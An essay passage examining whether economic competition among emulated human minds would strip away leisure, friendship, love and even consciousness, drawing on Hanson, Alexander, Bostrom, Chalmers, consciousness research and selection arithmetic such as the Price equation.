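The tendency for fertility to run in families seems to depend on modern conditions. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an analysis of nearly 11,000 English mother-daughter pairs from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, which found a correlation of only 0.02 between mothers' and daughters' fertility. When few couples limited births, wanting a large family had little effect on how many children they had. Contraception may have made that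 desire affect family size, and so exposed it to selection.

Arenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that the Collins and Page model implies ever-rising fertility in countries past the transition, while rich countries have seen the opposite for half a century. They offer a simpler model with two types of women, one with high fertility and one with low. Suppose that daughters of low-fertility women always become low-fertility women. The high-fertility group then grows only if this product exceeds 1:

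daughters per high-fertility woman × share of those daughters who stay high-fertility

In the worked example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters are also high-fertility, which gives 0.96 high-fertility daughters per woman. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. Even with these additions, the population shrinks by a little over 1% per generation in the long run, although mothers and daughters closely resemble each other in fertility.

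Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that high-fertility groups will keep having more children. Fertility was falling in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined. In India, it was falling in all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but lifetime fertility fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

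They show that inheritance doesn't guarantee growth, but they accept that a group with enough children and few departures could still grow without limit. The Amish currently meet that condition easily. Six children per woman means about three daughters, and with 85% staying, about 2.5 of them remain in the group. At that retention rate, fertility would have to fall below about 2.4 children per woman before the group began to shrink.

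Losing members may even strengthen such a group. A commenter on *retrospective on shall the religious inherit the earth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, cites an argument by Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran that each generation of Amish loses the people least suited to Amish life. The share who leave had reportedly fallen from 18–24% to 10–15%. Selection for people inclined to stay could explain the fall, but so could stronger communities or better incomes.

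Hanson now doubts that selection will reverse the decline soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a later blog post, he notes that selection did not visibly reverse it during the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires, or in the past few centuries. He adds that if the Amish or Israel's ultra-Orthodox Haredim replaced everyone else, their culture would probably drift too. Lionel Page answered in the comments that anyone who predicts permanent decline must explain how culture can keep overcoming an inherited effect that accumulates. One possible explanation, from earlier work by Kolk and colleagues that Arenberg's group cites, is that people would keep inventing new low-fertility ways of life.

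### How long the exception could last

Assadi concedes that the modern world looks shaped as much by choice as by competition. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and restricting it probably reduces their output. One of his two reasons not to assume this freedom will last is Hanson's argument that income growth must end and population may then catch up. Current birth rates make this argument less pressing for biological humans.

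His other point, that rapid technical change keeps any one set of practices from taking over, doesn't depend on fertility. Today's variety of customs is therefore weak evidence about which of them could survive a long competition if technology changed more slowly.

A reader who commented on the 2009 essay objected that Hanson had no good reason to assume everyone would be free to reproduce. The reader argued that authorities would restrict reproduction where it caused problems, especially for themselves, so some regions might be crowded and poor while others stayed rich. Hanson's proviso about central controls already allows for this. It is less clear whether such controls would last, since regions that limited their numbers would face the same pressure from faster-growing neighbours as Bostrom's country that taxed drudgery. Regulators of uploads could at least inspect the hardware that every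 copy needs.

Departures would protect uploaded populations much less than they protect ours, because a copy starts out with its original's wish to multiply. If each mind in a clan paid for one extra copy per round and 10% of the enlarged clan then changed their minds and left, the clan would still grow by 80%. Still, the wish to multiply can weaken even in groups where selection favours it. Birth rates have fallen in almost every kind of society within a few generations, faster than selection could have changed people. Copies could lose the wish in the same way if they shared a culture that discouraged it.

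## The reply that human habits survive because they are useful

Hanson expects the dreamtime to end, but he doesn't think minds would then give up everything except work. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, he argues that habits change less through moral progress than through people adapting to new situations. The emulated workers he describes have adapted to low pay and harsh competition, yet they still fall in love, pray and take time off. Alexander reviewed the book in 2016 and predicted that competition would soon lead to such habits being edited out. Hanson replied that people have these habits largely because the habits help get things done.

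### How emulated workers would live

Most ems in *The Age of Em* are copies of about a thousand people, who are as able and driven as Olympic medallists or heads of state. They love their jobs and work hard for at least half of their waking hours. Firms typically copy a whole team at once, and its members work, socialise and retire together. Hanson thinks they would mostly befriend one another because this keeps the team's output steady.

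Sex would be purely for recreation, and some ems might suppress the desire for it, but Hanson expects the demand for romance and lasting couples to persist. Clans would know from long experience which of their members get along, and older copies of a couple might arrange the match. If employers wanted more men than women, or the reverse, the partner in less demand could run slowly and speed up when the couple met. A depressed or lovesick em would not be treated, and a copy saved before the trouble began might take over.

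He also expects ems to reverse the modern trend away from religion and open ritual, perhaps with more group singing. Existing faiths could continue once they had clarified their teaching on the deaths and sins of copies. Art would fare less well, because ems would be poorer and know each other better, and so would show off less than people do. Hanson thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity altogether, but their inclinations towards art, sex and parenting may weaken.

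### How Hanson derives this from the present

The forecasts come mainly from two present-day patterns, one of which is the character of productive workers. Hanson predicts that ems will tend to be married, religious and conscientious, and to rise early, because he thinks people like that are more productive now.

The other pattern is that poor nations put more weight on conformity, marriage, religion, hard work and trust in authority, while rich nations put more on self-direction, tolerance, pleasure and leisure. Hanson suggests that farming societies used social pressure to make people act against the habits of their forager ancestors, and that wealth has weakened this pressure. Since ems would live near subsistence, he expects their values to move back towards those of farmers, except about sex. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes the resulting em society as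 much more conformist and communal than today's industrial societies.

Anders Sandberg, who has also written on brain emulation, says in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Hanson assumes things will go on as they have in the past, or as mainstream theory predicts, unless something in the scenario gives a reason for change. Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expects the analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures where his key assumptions hold.

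Both inferences are weaker than the book's confident detail suggests. Farmers feared famine, disease and raids, and Hanson's explanation of their values relies on such fears. Ems would be poor but would not go hungry or get sick, and their main fear might be losing the income that pays for their hardware. Nobody knows whether that kind of poverty would make them religious.

The link between marriage and productivity could arise because marriage steadies people or because steady people are more likely to marry. The difference hardly matters while firms can only choose among existing people, because a firm that picks productive workers gets more married ones either way. It would matter a great deal once firms could edit minds, because if steadiness leads to marriage, they could keep the steadiness and remove the wish for a spouse.

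### Alexander's prediction

Hanson himself wrote that the most productive ems might accept changes that greatly reduced their desire for sex and intimate bonds. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Alexander replied that a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this. He expected the change to come "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em".

He expected quick progress for two reasons. Researchers today can't open a person's brain and experiment on it without killing the patient or breaking the law. Researchers on ems could make thousands of copies of one volunteer, run a randomised trial and reload a saved copy of anyone they harmed. Drugs would also be easier to use, because a simulated drug could act on one small region of the brain and there would be no body to suffer side effects.

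Alexander's main example was stimulants. If a simulated stimulant sharpened attention with no drawbacks, employers would have no reason to let workers go without it, and workers might become unable to let their minds drift. He mentioned a song about an em that drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy, and thought its employer would raise its dose rather than delete it. He feared even more that employers might control the reward centres of their workers' brains, so that workers would never want to think about anything but their task. Widespread disgust wouldn't prevent this if firms could copy the 1% of people who agreed to it.

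Alexander thought this path could end in an "ascended economy", in which algorithms own and run companies that sell only to other such companies. His follow-up post, Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, looks for ways this could begin and finds mainly accidents. For example, one firm might turn steel into mining robots while another used the robots to mine steel, and the two could trade forever without serving anyone. The post drops Hanson's assumption that human-like ems do much of the work, so it adds little to the claim that employers would hollow out ems. Alexander also wrote that he didn't expect the future to look like this.

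### Hanson's answer

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Part of his reply was about value, since he thought Alexander could see no worth in people absorbed in their work. The rest was about productivity, and there he wrote that Alexander had "too little respect for the functionality of human behaviors and mind design".

He gave several examples. Breaks raise output, and the gains don't seem to depend much on how motivated the worker is. A wandering mind loses time on the current task but may find a hidden problem or opportunity. Workers who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships.

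His general argument was that these behaviours, and the parts of the brain behind them, arose because they helped our ancestors compete. Even in a very competitive economy, it would therefore make sense to "repair, reform, and repurpose" them rather than throw most of them out and start again. He accepted that the most competitive minds wouldn't be exactly like ours.

### Usefulness in a new environment

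Hanson's dreamtime argument shows why past usefulness is uncertain evidence of future usefulness. In the book he adds that foragers made music, told stories and argued about politics partly to show off their abilities and win allies, and that people still do these things without noticing that they are often far less useful now. If industrial life could separate so many habits from their uses within a few centuries, the move from bodies to software could separate more. Sexual desire is the obvious candidate to lose its use, since ems would reproduce by copying.

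Hanson's argument is stronger for social traits, because an em would work with minds much like its own. A worker who can't return favours does badly among colleagues who remember them. He expects the longest-lasting features of the mind to include those that support social interaction and those that act as shared standards. A worker gains little by dropping a standard, such as a common language, that others still use.

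Copying whole teams would weaken this protection. A firm could change every member of a team at once, and a team whose members dealt mostly with each other would lose little by becoming strange to outsiders. Traits that ems needed for dealing with other teams and clans would be safer than traits they used only within their own team.

### Useful as a package

Hanson used Alexander himself as evidence, because Alexander wrote long essays in his spare time despite having a demanding job. Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress Alexander's wandering thoughts would make him much more productive overall, and said an em economy would want many copies of him more or less as he was. This is good evidence that a mind with ordinary human habits can be extremely productive, but it doesn't show that all of those habits contribute or that every copy would need them all.

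Copying could let a firm get the benefit of rest while almost none of its workers rest. According to figures in Hanson's book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest, so breaks take up about a tenth of the working day. Alexander's review describes a way round this. One original em takes a holiday every day, and each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, but at any moment 99.9% of the firm's ems are working. Studies of today's workers can measure how much breaks and good moods raise output, but even a large benefit wouldn't stop a firm from giving all the rest to one em.

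Daydreaming could go the same way. Hanson expects one em to plan a project and then split into many copies that carry it out. The planner may need to daydream to notice hidden problems, while copies that spend an hour following the plan may not. He also expects most ems at any one time to be short-lived spurs. A spur with an hour left has little reason to play office politics or look for love. His examples therefore fit long-lived ems better than they fit most ems.

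### Repair or redesign

In Overcoming Bias' *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson argues that if ems arrive before ordinary software displaces most workers, designers will go on fitting trade, war and politics to human minds for longer, and later software will inherit more from them. He compares human minds to Microsoft's systems in 1990. A Microsoft engineer who wanted to influence the software of 2016 should have hoped that those systems would stay dominant, because other programmers would then have kept building on the engineer's work.

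This reply is plausible as long as nobody can build a better worker from scratch. Hanson assumes that ems will know too little about their own brains to reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks. But in the same post he predicts that ems would look for ways to take emulations apart and modify them, and would do this better than humans would have without ems. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) adds that larger changes to em brains would probably come with better theories of how the parts work. He expects most individual changes to be small, so minds, jobs and social relations would slowly change together.

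The incentive to search would be strong. A commenter on his reply to Alexander pointed out that any company would prefer an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power. If the researchers who developed that em took 5% of its wages as a licence fee, they could collect 5% of a whole industry's pay until someone did better. Emulated researchers could also run much faster than humans, so the search need not take much calendar time. A fixed pool of scanned people would limit what selection alone could achieve, but redesign could go beyond it.

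Reuse may also preserve parts of minds without preserving anyone who enjoys having them. Hanson expects the makers of ordinary robots to borrow subsystems that resemble parts of em brains. A language module in a delivery system would have a design inherited from humans, but it wouldn't be a person who likes conversation. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario ends similarly, and Sandberg's review on aleph.se also connects Alexander's fear to Bostrom's paper.

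Hanson replied that he was not "trying to offer any long term assurances", and that it was reasonable to worry about what would be lost. His claim covers only the early em era, which he expects to last a calendar year or two. A typical em would experience that as one or two thousand years, so the claim matters a great deal for the billions or trillions of ems who might live then. If he is right, their lives would include love, friends and pride in their work.

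The reply does much less to answer Bostrom, who asked how competition would turn out in the end. Delaying the loss by two calendar years would help mainly if someone used the time to prevent it. Ems who still cared about friendship or music could try to make rules to protect those things, and Hanson thinks that human institutions could carry over into an em society more easily than into one run by ordinary robots. The protective rules would have to cover the redesign of ems as well as copying.

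### Friendship kept for coordination

Suppose two teams of ems do the same job for twelve hours a day. Members of one team are friends and spend half an hour a day chatting. They also catch each other's mistakes and hand over work without bargaining, which makes them 6% more productive per hour. In the remaining 11.5 hours they produce as much as the other team would in about 12.2 hours, so firms copy the friends. The numbers are invented, but this is the kind of case Hanson has in mind.

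If someone then finds a tweak that makes team members trust each other without the chat, the altered team can work the full twelve hours at the higher rate and produce about 4% more than the friends do. Competition, which earlier favored the friends over the unfriendly team, now favors the altered team, so the conversation disappears.

Much of what people value in friendship could survive this. Members would still help each other and give honest warnings, and they might feel real warmth if warmth were the most efficient way to produce that behaviour. Friendship that exists because it raises output need not feel calculating to the friends. Parental love probably evolved because it helped genes spread, but parents don't love their children for that reason.

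Other parts would depend on whether they were profitable. Ems would have little time for friends outside the team, or for a friend who had retired to a slower speed. Under the reward control that Alexander feared, an employer could make workers enjoy the company of whoever they were assigned to that week. The pleasure would be real, but it would no longer depend much on what the other person was like.

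Competition might still protect a deeper kind of loyalty, because people rely most on friends who won't drop them for personal gain. Hanson suggests that ems may let their team-mates read the surface of their minds, which would make half-hearted loyalty hard to hide. Teams whose members put each other first might therefore work better together. This loyalty would cost a firm money whenever a friend's interests clashed with the job, so the firm would have a reason to keep such clashes rare. Copying and retiring whole teams together would help, because no member would have to choose between staying at work and leaving with a friend.

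## Whether consciousness could be selected away

Friendship and rest affect a worker's output, so a firm could in principle measure their value, but the value of consciousness is harder to measure. A mind is conscious if being that mind feels like something, as tasting coffee or having a headache does. Philosophers call these felt qualities "qualia". Competition might preserve qualia in emulated minds, or it might favour workers that do the same jobs and feel nothing, depending on what consciousness does, if anything, for the mind that has it.

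### What selection would do

Consciousness may help a mind perform some tasks. For example, a brain may need felt experience to combine scattered information when it meets something new, so a mind without it would do some jobs worse. Selection would then protect consciousness in those jobs until an unconscious system could do the same work at lower cost. If an unconscious version of a worker ran on 70% of the hardware and did 95% of the work, it would produce about 36% more per unit of hardware and replace the original. If it did only 60% of the work, it would produce about 14% less per unit of hardware, and firms would keep the conscious worker.

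Consciousness might instead be a side effect of a design that works well, contributing nothing to its performance. Human blood is red because the protein that carries its oxygen happens to be red. Octopuses use a copper-based protein, and their blood is blue. In that case, selection would keep consciousness while brain-like designs performed best and lose it when another design overtook them, even if nobody objected to consciousness.

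Consciousness could also have no effect on behaviour and no fixed tie to any design. Conscious and unconscious minds would then earn the same, and the mix would depend on accidents, such as which clans happened to be conscious. Exact copying would not change the mix within a clan, but a redesign made for some other reason could. This view is hard to accept because it implies that the feeling of pain plays no part in making people say that something hurts.

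Natural selection would have spread consciousness whether it was useful in itself or a by-product of a useful design, so the fact that consciousness evolved doesn't settle which view is right.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A faithful emulation would have the same experiences as the original brain if experience depends only on how a brain is organised. The best-known argument that it does comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defines a system's functional organisation by its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. He argues that two systems with the same organisation, described in enough detail to determine all their behaviour, have the same experiences whatever they are made of.

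To argue that a silicon system organised exactly like his brain would be conscious, David Chalmers first supposes that it would feel nothing. He then imagines surgeons replacing his neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did, while he watches basketball players in bright red and yellow. If the supposition is right, his experience is gone by the last replacement, so it must have either vanished at a single step or faded along the way.

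Chalmers thinks experience is very unlikely to disappear suddenly, because swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules, would then switch off a whole field of experience. If experience fades instead, there must be a halfway person, whom he calls Joe, who sees a tepid pink where Chalmers saw bright red. Joe's brain still processes everything as before, so he believes and insists that the uniforms are bright. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it more plausible that experience never fades.

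The philosopher John Searle had imagined such a patient differently, as someone who knows he is going blind and hears his own voice say that he sees red. Chalmers replied that a new belief requires some change in processing, which the thought experiment rules out. He also considered blind people with brain damage who insist they can see, but argued that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not.

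In a second thought experiment, Chalmers supposes that a silicon brain might see blue where his own sees red. If his brain were replaced a tenth at a time, at least one step would have to change the colour he saw by enough to notice. Surgeons could install the silicon circuit for that step beside the matching neurons and add a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the colour he saw when looking at an apple, but he would notice nothing, which Chalmers called absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, answered that introspection might well miss such a change.

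Chalmers said both arguments made his principle plausible but did not prove it. Mogensen (2025) gives the main objection to the first in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Suppose a conscious experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and it has to be brain activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing carrying it counts as a brain. No single replacement turns it from a brain into something else.

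On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, and certain that he has no other. He never sees pink and calls it red, and his experience doesn't switch off at any definite step, so the view avoids both outcomes that Chalmers finds unacceptable. Mogensen acknowledges that the objection relies on disputed assumptions about vagueness and about consciousness involving the whole brain. It shows only that someone can consistently deny that silicon minds are conscious, not that the denial is true. Mogensen also reports a simpler complaint from the philosopher Ned Block, who argues that Joe's introspection is failing badly and that calling him healthy because his organisation is unchanged assumes what Chalmers set out to prove.

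Even if Chalmers is right about the chips, his conclusion may not extend to emulations. Each chip replaces one neuron, whereas an ordinary computer stores the states of all the neurons in memory and updates them with shared processors. Whether the computer has the brain's organisation depends on how its physical parts are matched to the neurons. If it does have that organisation, competition among exact copies could never remove consciousness.

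### Trimming the mind and hiring out its functions

Chalmers's principle applies only to systems organised in the same way, and firms would have good reason to change how emulations are organised. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expects enormous spending on computational shortcuts, because a small saving would be repeated across millions of copies. A shortcut that gives the same output through fewer internal steps changes the organisation, as does sending an emulation's arithmetic to an outside module, so the principle would not cover either case.

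In this later version of the outsourcing scenario, Bostrom separates the loss of feeling from the loss of consciousness. Pleasure and pain might disappear because they are a poor way to motivate an artificial agent with no animal ancestry, and an explicit formula that scores outcomes might work better. Consciousness might disappear if repeated modifications took emulations far from their human form, or if engineers built other minds from scratch. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely this is.

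Outsourcing one function would probably do little harm to an emulation's consciousness. Using a calculator instead of doing long division doesn't make a person less conscious. But an emulation might go on to outsource its speech, memory, planning and choice of goals, and nobody knows which of these functions consciousness depends on, or whether it depends instead on how they are connected.

The argument about Joe doesn't help here, because it depends on his mind working exactly as before. Chalmers points out that experience also fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, but the person's abilities fade with it. A trimmed mind could lose experience in the same way, along with its ability to notice the loss, while its hired language module might still generate reports of pleasant feelings for customers.

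Consciousness might also survive as a signal of other good qualities, but Bostrom's doubts about art as a signal apply here too. And employers can't see consciousness, so they can't reward it as a signal.

### What people do without awareness

Experiments on people give some idea of how much a brain can do without conscious experience. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their field of view but can still respond to things there. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who could point to lights fairly accurately and usually tell a cross from a circle when pressed to guess. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported on a man who had lost the visual cortex on both sides but still walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything.

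Researchers disagree about whether blindsight patients lack visual experience. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that they have degraded conscious vision that they hesitate to call seeing. D.B. sometimes reported a feeling that something was there. The patients also perform much worse than people with normal sight, so blindsight doesn't show that vision works as well without experience.

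In a 1998 masking experiment, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to press one key for numbers above five and another for numbers below it. Before each number they flashed another for 43 milliseconds, between strings of random letters that kept people from noticing it. Responses were faster when the hidden number fell on the same side of five as the visible one. Critics suggested that people had merely learned to link particular digits with particular keys, and later experiments with new digits only partly answered this objection.

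Claims about harder tasks have held up less well. Asael Sklar and colleagues reported in 2012 that people could solve short subtractions without consciously seeing them. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the data in 2018 and found that the result depended on choices in the analysis. All these studies have to establish that participants saw nothing, but a test with too few trials can miss weak awareness.

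Practice can also reduce the attention a task needs. Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had people search for letters from one set among letters from another. After about 2,100 trials the search was fast and nearly effortless. When the experimenters swapped the two sets, people did worse than beginners and needed hundreds of trials to recover. Since the participants saw the letters throughout, the experiment shows that practised work needs little attention, but not whether it needs conscious experience. The amnesic patient H.M. learned to trace a star in a mirror over three days without remembering that he had practised, but he was conscious every time, so his case doesn't settle the question either.

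### What seems to need awareness

People seem to need awareness when they have to act against a habit. In 1994 James Debner and Larry Jacoby flashed a word, showed its first letters and asked people to complete them with any *other* word. People avoided the flashed word after a long flash, but after a very short one they used it more often than people who had not been shown it. The word influenced them, but they could not use it to follow the instruction. They may, however, have half seen the word and not been confident enough to rule it out.

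Awareness also seems to matter for linking events across a gap in time. Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a sound followed by a puff of air to the eye while they watched a silent film. When the sound lasted until the puff, people learned to blink at the sound whether or not they noticed the connection. When a silence of up to a second separated the two, only those who could later describe the connection learned to blink.

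This is a correlation, and learning the response might have helped people notice the pattern. In 2009 Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found similar learning across a gap in some patients diagnosed as vegetative. The experiment did not show whether those patients were conscious and their doctors had missed it, or whether this kind of learning doesn't need consciousness.

If the pattern holds, an emulated planner facing new problems would be more likely to need conscious experience than a short-lived copy repeating a practised task. But the evidence comes from human brains, so it can't show that software built differently would need experience to do the same things. It also doesn't show that a worker could be unconscious all day, because the unconscious abilities were found in people who were mostly conscious and had understood the instructions.

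### Two theories and no agreed measure

Scientists do not agree on a test that would settle such cases. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) had supporters of the two rival theories commit to their predictions in advance. Global neuronal workspace theory, which Dehaene advocates, associates consciousness with the broadcast of information across large parts of the brain, according to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to how far a system's parts affect one another as a single whole, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain.

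The team showed images such as faces and letters to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, implanted electrodes. Supporters of Tononi's theory had predicted lasting synchrony among areas at the back of the brain, but the team did not find it. Workspace supporters had predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Other predictions on each side held up, so the results weakened both theories but refuted neither. Because everyone saw the images clearly, the experiment did not directly compare seeing with not seeing.

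There are many other theories of consciousness. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based in the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count of more than 200.

Whether an emulated mind would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Mogensen notes that Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain architecture would not be conscious. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch hold that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, because its circuits don't affect one another as neurons do. People who accept different theories could therefore disagree about whether an emulation is conscious, even with complete access to its code and hardware.

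### What an observer could detect

An observer in an economy of emulated minds could use records to see which functions each clan had trimmed or outsourced, how much hardware this saved, and which jobs the altered minds then did badly. If every mind that lost some ability to combine information failed at new problems, that would be good evidence that the ability was useful, but it would not show that the ability required conscious experience.

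Asking the workers whether they are conscious would not settle the matter either. Chalmers remarks that there would be no point in performing his switching experiment on himself, because he already knows that he would report no change. He would report this whether or not his principle is true. A faithful emulation would likewise claim to be conscious whether or not it was, while a redesigned one would say whatever its designers or customers had encouraged.

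Consciousness could therefore disappear from such an economy without any fall in output or complaints from the workers. It could also survive every redesign while observers believed it had gone. They could still measure how far each mind had moved from the organisation of the brain it came from. If Chalmers is right, rules limiting this distance would protect consciousness, but the economy would lose any efficiency the forbidden redesigns would have brought.

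## How fast selection could change emulated minds, and where it stops

A rule limiting how far firms may redesign emulated minds would work only if it took effect before competition had reshaped the population. Simple algebra gives a rough estimate of how long that reshaping would take. It also suggests that selection among the people first scanned would run out of differences to act on, so any further change would have to come from altering minds.

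### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. One part arises because some members leave more successors than others, and the other because successors differ from the members they came from. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as follows:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

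Here z is a trait, such as the minutes a mind spends on music each day, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average. The number of successors a mind leaves is w, and its average is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if minds with more of the trait leave more successors and negative if they leave fewer. In the second part, Δz is the difference in the trait between a mind and its successors, and E is an average over all minds.

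Suppose half of a population plays music for 60 minutes a day and the other half never plays, so the average is 30 minutes. In each round of copying, every 100 non-players leave 100 successors and every 100 players leave 98. The covariance between fitness and playing time is −0.3 and average fitness is 0.99, so selection lowers average playing time by about 18 seconds. Now suppose each copy also plays 36 seconds more a day than its original, because it hears its colleagues play. The second part of the equation is then +36 seconds, and average playing time rises by about 18 seconds even though selection lowers it.

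Critics object to the many applications that drop the second part. Dropping it would be a serious mistake with emulated minds, because a copy inherits whatever its original has learned.

Some critics also call the equation a tautology. Frank has used the word too, but he meant only that the equation restates a total in a more useful form, as much of mathematics does. He accepts that it doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. A forecast needs further assumptions about who leaves more copies and how accurately those copies inherit traits.

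### How quickly a rare type spreads

Assume that copying is exact and that members of one type leave 1 + s times as many successors as everyone else in each round. The type's odds, meaning its numbers divided by everyone else's, then grow by the same factor every time:

odds after t rounds = starting odds × (1 + s)ᵗ

Growth of the whole population cancels out, because it affects both sides of the ratio equally.

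A type that starts as one mind in a million and has a 1% advantage per round (s = 0.01) would make up half the population after about 1,390 rounds. It reaches half when its odds reach 1, which requires 1.01ᵗ to equal about a million, so t = ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01). That takes under four years at one round a day and about 1,390 years at one round a year.

| Advantage per round | Rounds from one in a million to half | Time at one round a day |
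|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 13,800 | 38 years |
| 1% | about 1,390 | 3.8 years |
| 10% | about 145 | 5 months |
| 100% | about 20 | 20 days |

The size of the advantage matters much more than how rare the type is at the start. With a 1% advantage, a type that began as one person among 8 billion would need about 2,290 rounds, only 65% more than one that began as one in a million. A type that began at 1% of the population would need about 460. People who would gladly give up music for higher pay are probably much more common than one in a million, so 460 rounds may be the more accurate figure for leisure.

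Hanson claims that human habits would last through the early em era, which he expects to take a calendar year or two. At one round a day, a one-in-a-million type with a 1% advantage would still make up only about one in 700 of the population after two years. It would need an advantage of about 1.9% to reach half the population by then. Human habits could therefore survive the early em era even if competition were already selecting against them.

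Copying a mind does not by itself count as a round of selection. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that limited resources don't cause much selection unless a large share of the population repeatedly dies and frees them. Suppose a firm copies a worker from the same archive every morning and deletes the copy every night. If each clan keeps the same hardware, thousands of copies can come and go without changing any clan's share. If a tenth of all hardware goes to new owners each day, the daily advantage is a tenth as large, and the type in the first example needs 38 years.

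The formula also leaves out luck. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads at roughly twice its advantage, or 6% for a 3% advantage. If copying depended heavily on chance, a lone mind with a 1% advantage would usually leave no lasting line of copies, but a clan with thousands of copies would be fairly safe from dying out.

Selection favors a trait only if it gives its bearers an advantage over others. Yudkowsky's example is a gene that makes its bearer save the whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because everyone else benefits as much as the bearer does. Similarly, a clan whose art or honesty benefited all clans equally would not grow relative to the others, and would shrink relative to them if it alone spent the effort and resources. Competition between groups might change this.

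### What selecting for output does to other traits

Firms would mostly choose minds for their output. A trait that people value would then change because it tends to go with high or low output, even if no employer cared about it. Biologists call this a correlated response.

The standard formula follows from the Price equation. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) explains that the second part of the equation is zero if offspring resemble their parents on average. To a first approximation, the change in each trait is then its covariance with the traits under selection, multiplied by how steeply fitness rises with them. If fitness depends directly on output alone, average output changes by its variance times the slope of fitness with respect to output, and average love of music changes by its covariance with output times the same slope. The ratio of the two changes therefore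 doesn't depend on the slope.

The result is simplest in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 2% lie more than two above it. Under exact copying:

shift in the valued trait = r × shift in output

Here r is the correlation between the trait and output, and ranges from −1 to 1. In ordinary breeding the response is smaller, because offspring inherit only part of what makes their parents unusual.

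To see how large the shift in output could be, suppose firms found the most productive person alive and filled the economy with copies. Chen and Tyler (1999), in *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples*, give a formula for the expected highest value among n people drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

expected highest value = Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n))

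Φ⁻¹ gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a given share of the population lies. The formula puts the best of 8 billion people about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so having eight million times as many candidates only doubles the distance.

If r = 0.3, filling the economy with copies of the best worker would be expected to raise the valued trait by 0.3 × 6.4, or about 1.9 standard deviations, to a level above that of about 97% of people today. If r = −0.1, the trait would be expected to fall by about 0.6 standard deviations, to a level below that of about three-quarters of people. Because this correlation is so weak, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that the best worker had more of the trait than average.

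Hanson expects about a thousand clans to dominate, not one. The top thousand of 8 billion people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in output, so the shifts would be about 1.6 standard deviations up and 0.5 down. With the downward shift, around 300 of the thousand clans would still love music more than the average person does now. A weak negative correlation with output would therefore make the trait less common but not come close to eliminating it.

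Output here means what a mind earns per unit of hardware, because those earnings pay for copies. If time spent on music reduces earnings, the correlation r between the trait and output already includes that loss. A trait that seriously interfered with work might have a correlation of −0.5, and selecting the single best worker would then lower the trait by 3.2 standard deviations.

### Whether the correlation holds at the extreme

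Both examples assume that traits follow a normal distribution and that a correlation found among ordinary people still holds 6.4 standard deviations above the average. These assumptions are hard to check because almost nobody is that far above the average.

The essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015) discusses a milder effect, which the formula already includes by multiplying by r. Someone who is extreme on one trait is usually less extreme on a related one. For example, the average height in America's top basketball league is about 6 feet 7 inches, yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in it. Performance also depends on traits such as agility and strength, and some of the moderately tall, who far outnumber the extremely tall, will be unusually agile and strong.

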